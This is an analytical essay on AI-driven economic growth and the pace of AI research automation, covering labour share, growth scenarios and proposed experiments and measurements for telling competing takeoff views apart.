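The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) hardly affects this result. When AI does so little of the work, its contribution depends almost entirely on how much people use it and how much it helps. Today's low productivity growth is therefore weak evidence about how much the remaining tasks will limit output later.

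The productivity figures so far are mainly evidence of slow adoption. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Frey attributes this to the time people spend checking AI's work. If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from ten hours to one but a lawyer then needs four hours to check it, the whole job is twice as fast, not ten times.

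### Computing's share of income

Computing has a longer record than AI. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs, is below one, computing's share of income should fall as it gets cheaper. Jones reports that its share of American output fell from about 4.5% in 2000 to about 3%, even as computers became more widespread.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. In the CES function, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else changes in proportion to

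(relative price of computing)^(1 − σ)

Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, computing's share would have fallen from 4.5% to 0.9%. Price alone would explain a fall to 3% only if σ were about 0.8. But σ could still be 0.3 if firms kept finding new uses for computers, which would have pushed the share back up. The fall therefore supports a σ below one but doesn't establish how far below.

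Jones also calculates that infinite software would make the economy only 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP. That figure assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.5. The gain would be 0.9% if σ were 0.3, and 4% if it were two thirds. All three figures assume that software keeps doing only the tasks it does now, but AI lets software take over others.

Economists quoted by the newsletter Import AI argue that earlier fast-improving technologies complemented human labour across the economy, while AI may replace it. This difference limits what we can learn about AI from the history of computing. If AI does an accountant's whole job, no human task is left to limit output in that job, and AI's share of income can rise as it gets cheaper.

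Import AI's figures show American spending on AI computing growing from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, nearly sixfold, while capacity more than tripled each year. Spending therefore rose even though each unit of capacity became at least a third cheaper over the two years. Taken literally, the income-share test would put σ above one, but spending on any new technology rises as it spreads, and much of this money is being invested before the revenue arrives.

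### Employee pay below half of income

Labour's share of income is equally ambiguous. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to the International Business Times, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half.

The fall in labour's share of income could mean that machines are taking over work faster than the remaining human tasks gain in value, but AI does too little work to explain much of it. On Korinek and colleagues' figures, people used AI for about 1.4% of their work in mid-2026. Even if the owners of machines had captured all the income from that work, labour's share would have dropped by less than one percentage point. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* concludes that fully automating production would sharply raise growth as well as lower labour's share, but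 the latest productivity growth of 2.1% is no higher than the average for the current business cycle.

Market power is another possible cause of the fall in labour's share. In a talk reposted by the blog survival8 (2026), Jones said that the share had fallen by roughly 10% in 25 years and that economists disagreed about whether automation or market power was responsible. The AI investment boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers. Carollo and colleagues found that prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs had risen, which would raise suppliers' profits.

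### Moll and Imas's case for 4–5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

One recommendation is to think about how rich the economy will be before thinking about growth rates. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and increasing it tenfold in the same period requires 16.6% a year.

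Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows an explosion. Extra machines normally add less and less to output because there are too few workers to use them. If machines replace the workers, this limit disappears. In the simplest version,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Under full automation, an economy that invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year grows by 10% a year if each dollar of capital produces 75 cents of annual output. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, capital is worth 3.5 times annual output, so each dollar produces about 29 cents and growth would be under 1%. Full automation therefore brings double-digit growth only if the new machines are much more productive than today's capital or people invest far more.

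Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions at once. These include fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever firms automate. If automated industries account for 20% of spending and grow by 50% a year, while the rest grows by 2%, the economy grows by 11.6%. If automated goods become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, growth falls to 4.4%. Messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services in which buyers value human contact would all hold growth back in this way.

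The other three conditions are that people buy the extra output and firms invest to produce it, that AI-enabled cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain, and that AI automates research well enough for technology itself to grow explosively.

However, double-digit growth may not require all five. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, with σ at about 0.6. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. Averages can also hide a late acceleration. If output grows by 2% a year for ten years and 10.4% a year for the next five, it doubles in 15 years, an average of about 4.7% a year. Moll and Imas's 4–5% could therefore be right on average even if growth reached double digits by the end.

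### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' paper contains a similar counterexample. Of the three scenarios in their model, only the extreme one reaches double-digit growth, and it does so with almost no contribution from faster research and no automation of physical work. The paper does not attach probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
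| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current growth figures can't rule out even the extreme scenario.

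Investment is a stronger reason to doubt the extreme scenario, in which the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Since the capital stock is 3.5 times annual output, the extra capital is worth about two years of American GDP. Companies would have to build it in three and a half years, spending more than half of GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. By comparison, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that in 2026. The higher figure is about 2.4% of GDP.

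Korinek and colleagues respond that most of the new capital would be computers, which companies can build within a year or two and finance worldwide. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost. But the model doesn't separate computers from other capital or include people's decisions about saving. When capital responds less readily to demand, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%. The model also omits accelerants, including robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so its growth figures could be too low if these accelerants arrive before 2030.

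### Weak consumer demand as a bottleneck

Most growth models assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, drops that assumption. In its model, automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, so investment takes up a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one. Firms expect weaker demand and stop investing in further automation. In the paper's simulation of this case, growth rises at first and later falls below its historical rate of 2% a year, although the technology would have allowed more automation.

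Weak consumer demand may take a long time to become a bottleneck, because consumption can fall as a share of output and still grow in total. If workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 50%, consumption in Anthropic's extreme scenario would fall from 74% to 68% of output. It would still be about a fifth higher than without AI, because output would be so much larger. Demand becomes a bottleneck only if consumption's share falls faster than output rises, or if firms expect that to happen.

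Policy could also remove the problem. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, suggests a public investment fund that gives people a stake in the growing income from capital. In the BIS framework, the outcome also depends on how much innovation relies on consumer spending. AI companies that sell mainly to other firms or governments would depend less directly on consumers.

### Fast AI progress with slow economic growth

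A model's omissions can make its forecast too slow for AI's abilities and too fast for the economy. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model now looks too slow on automated research, while in Epoch AI's default simulation, growth accelerates massively within the first five years. Productivity growth, at 2.1%, does not yet show such an acceleration. Both errors are possible because an AI company can use its own systems in research long before most of the economy reorganises around them.

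Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. If these firms invest $760 billion in 2026, the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, that year's investment has to earn about $200 billion a year, or 0.6% of American GDP. Customers around the world could pay that much while AI's effect on growth remained hard to see.

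If annual spending doubled three more times, each year's investment would have to earn about $1.6 trillion a year, or 5% of today's US GDP. Customers would keep paying that much only if AI was worth at least that much to them. By then, either the economic gains would be large enough to show up in national figures, or companies would have to slow their spending on chips and AI progress would probably slow too.

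## Measurements that could tell the two views apart

Slow economic growth alongside fast AI progress is compatible with either view of what takeoff models omit. The views differ more in what they imply for the next few generations of AI models.

| What to watch | If frictions compound | If accelerants offset them |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on single tasks and on whole projects | The gap between them keeps widening | The gap opens, then narrows |
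| Time and money | Both move to the remaining tasks and stay there | Both move there until someone finds a way round those tasks |
| Forecast errors | Most forecasts are too fast | Some are too fast and some too slow |
| Slow spells | They last, or return with the next bottleneck | They end when companies reorganise work or change methods |

If whole projects caught up while people still did some of the work, that would count against compounding frictions. If the gap kept widening after companies had time to reorganise, that would count against offsetting accelerants.

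Programming already shows such a gap. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The gap fits the weak-link models, but one bottleneck is enough to produce it, so it isn't evidence that several frictions compound. Measuring whether the gap narrows once firms redesign their reviews would be more informative.

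Forecast errors take longer to interpret, because several in a row can fall in the same direction by chance. If each forecast were equally likely to be too fast or too slow, three in a row would all err in the same direction a quarter of the time, and six would about 3% of the time. So far, one model was too slow, the next too fast and its replacement too slow, which doesn't suggest a constant bias. But wrong inputs caused much of the error, so a fairer test would rerun each old model with the actual values of its inputs. If a model predicted that a milestone would take 10 months, the milestone took 15, and the rerun gives 14, omissions account for only about one month of the five-month error.

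### Giving research teams different amounts of compute and AI labour

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve AI software. Random budgets would avoid a weakness of company data, in which staff and chips usually grow together. Estimates from such data of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute range from about zero to 2.58.

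*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomising labour too, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI workers instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The CES function shows how large the differences between teams need to be. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when labour increases and compute for experiments stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weight.

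| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Managers are unlikely to know whether twice the researchers would add 37% or 41%, so the survey would reveal little about σ unless compute were an extreme bottleneck. A hundredfold increase in labour would distinguish the possible values of σ much better. A company can't hire a hundred times as many researchers for a month, but it could run a hundred times as many AI workers if it had enough spare chips.

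σ needs to be measured precisely because the limit on how much AI labour can speed up software progress rises steeply with it. Forethought calculates that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast if σ is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). If σ is two thirds, the limit is four times as fast. Suppose that teams with the same resources typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.6. To have an 80% chance of telling these two values of σ apart, an experiment would need about 120 teams in each group if labour differed tenfold between groups, but only about a dozen if it differed a hundredfold.

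A short experiment would also measure σ before the teams had time to change their methods, so the teams with little compute should continue for several months. If they start at half the pace of the well-supplied teams and stay there, compute is a lasting bottleneck. If they reach 80% of that pace by designing better experiments, reorganising the work has removed much of the bottleneck.

The results might still not apply to the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an improvement at that scale requires enough compute for a leading company's training run, which few organisations have.

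### Measuring software efficiency at the leading companies

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute. Tadepalli finds that knowing how fast efficiency improves would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs together would resolve 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from how efficiency interacts with them. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest.

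By itself, σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty. Experiments on compute and labour could still be useful, because Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments use, where σ may matter most.

A company could measure efficiency by recording, every few months, how much compute it needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of tests. It would need separate figures for training models and for running them. The figure for running models is fairly cheap to measure. For training, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies might have to train extra models that they would never use in products.

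With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply returns of 1.6, or 1.2 after counting the growth in compute for experiments. A 1.5-fold gain would imply returns of about 0.5, or 0.4 with the same adjustment. Either result would help tell the two views apart, but a gain between about 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold would put returns above 1 without the adjustment and below 1 with it.

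Efficiency can also improve while another bottleneck limits AI. Chan and colleagues point out that reaching 50% on a test could become cheaper every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%.

The data on research inputs also have gaps that better efficiency data would not fill. A company's own staff and chips are only part of the research input behind its progress. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, in which case counting them would raise the estimated returns.

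### Randomised trials of AI assistance

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust these results. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they chose not to submit some tasks because they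 didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

Time also became hard to measure because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

METR has since tried giving every participant AI and randomising which model they get. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

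In this design, everyone does the same task and nobody has to work without AI. But the result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps relative to no AI. Making a program run faster is also an unusually clear goal for research.

METR could test the weak-link prediction by adding a whole project to the same trial, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. Suppose a new model made the programming task 1.8 times as fast and the project only 1.2 times as fast. If the difference grew with each new model, the project's other tasks would be limiting progress. At $150 an hour, paying 40 participants would cost $48,000 for an eight-hour task and $960,000 for a four-week project, before paying for compute.

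Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people, AI and teams of both on the same tasks. If teams did better than AI alone, people would still be contributing something AI lacked. The size of the difference would depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, so results from different years would be hard to compare.

### Recording staff time, waiting time and spending

AI companies could learn about bottlenecks from their ordinary work. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what researchers are doing from their screens, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI's work. The main work would be building the software and protecting employees' privacy. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and how researchers spend their time can also change because the company's priorities change.

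These records, combined with the growth in code, would give an estimate of σ between coding and other research work. Kwa could only put σ at 0.5 or higher because he had to guess what share of their time researchers now spend coding. The closer that share is to its level before AI, the closer σ is to one. The estimate would be too high if researchers wrote extra code because they enjoyed it.

Waiting time would show whether compute is the next bottleneck. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with five spent on coding, three on waiting for chips and results, and two on interpretation. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the experiment takes 5.5 days, and waiting rises from 30% of the total to 55%. The share spent waiting will therefore rise at first in any case. Compute is a lasting bottleneck if the three days don't shrink as researchers try other methods. Companies would also have to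 record what people do while they wait, because a researcher with several experiments under way may lose little time.

The split of research spending between AI researchers and experiments offers a test similar to computing's share of income. If AI labour can't replace experiments, then as AI researchers get cheaper to run, they should take a smaller share of the research budget and experiments a larger one. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding, which points the other way, though any new use grows quickly from a small base.

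Staff surveys are easier to collect than these records but less reliable. METR reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

### Adding omitted factors one at a time, then in pairs

Forecasters can test how omitted factors combine without new data. They add one factor to a model, record the change in the result, remove it and try the next. Then they do the same with pairs of factors.

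| Factors added to the model | Speed if the losses multiply | If they add | If they overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Friction A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Friction B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A and B | 64 | 60 | 80 |

Testing A and B separately gives the same results in all three cases, so only the run with both shows how they combine. With a third friction of the same size, the results would be 51, 40 and 80.

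The forecaster has to decide in advance whether to measure speed or time. A 20% loss of speed makes takeoff 25% longer. If two such delays add up, takeoff is 50% longer and the speed falls to 67% of its original value. In a table of speeds, this looks as if the two delays partly overlap.

The most direct way to test the two views is to add a friction and an accelerant together. Suppose friction A alone lowers speed from 100 to 80, and accelerant C alone raises it from 100 to 125. Adding both would give 100 if they offset each other, or 80 if A had become a bottleneck that C does nothing to relieve.

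For ten factors, the test takes 56 runs: one with no added factors, ten with one and 45 with two. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs, which is still feasible for a fast model and would reveal effects that appear only when three or more factors are present.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues took a first step by changing their model so that a company has to train an AI system before software improvements take effect. This reduced the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. They could next add Trammell's limit on how well researchers can divide and coordinate their work, both alone and together with the training delay. The two effects may overlap, because a limit on coordination matters less if researchers are already waiting for a training run to finish.

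After each addition, the forecaster has to refit the model to past data. Otherwise the test counts twice any omitted factor whose effect the fitted parameters had already absorbed. The test shows only how factors combine in the equations. If a forecaster adds each friction as a multiplier on final output, the losses will multiply in the model even if they don't in reality. The forecaster therefore has to apply each factor to the quantity it directly affects, such as the supply of chips or the time a training run takes.

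### Results that would come too late

National growth figures will probably be the last evidence to settle the question. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, paths that end in stagnation and paths that end in explosive growth look almost identical for 75 years. Six yearly forecast errors would take six years to collect and would still not be independent if the same group made every forecast.

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff need answers within months. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. A year-long experiment started now could finish after AI had taken over much of the research it was meant to study. Designs can also become obsolete quickly, and METR was already redesigning its second trial six months after it began. The same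 experiments would still be useful if takeoff were a decade away.

The pairwise test could take weeks, and companies could start recording efficiency and waiting time immediately. Comparisons with work before AI are harder because nobody can go back and observe how researchers divided their time in 2023. Companies may be able to reconstruct some of this from old calendars and code records, the kinds of data Chen and Stratton used.

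### What outsiders can't test

Secrecy prevents outsiders from making several of these measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders cannot accurately calculate the returns to research or check whether AI labour is replacing experiments.

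Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. But Tadepalli could not use the results because the company published only totals. The full list would show which tasks remain to be automated and whether they are slowing the rest of the work. METR saw confidential evidence for its November assessment, but outsiders can't check its analysis of bottlenecks.

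The data companies do publish may be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported internal data, but a company can choose which figures to release. Impressive figures help with sales and recruitment, so published results may exaggerate accelerants. Companies also have reason to hide their most effective methods from competitors, which would make accelerants look weaker than they are.

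Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry averages. Averages could show, for example, how fast spending on compute is growing relative to spending on staff, but they would be less useful for finding bottlenecks. If experiments rose from 50% to 70% of the research budget at one company and fell from 70% to 50% at another of equal size, the average would not change, even though one might have hit a bottleneck and the other found a way round it.
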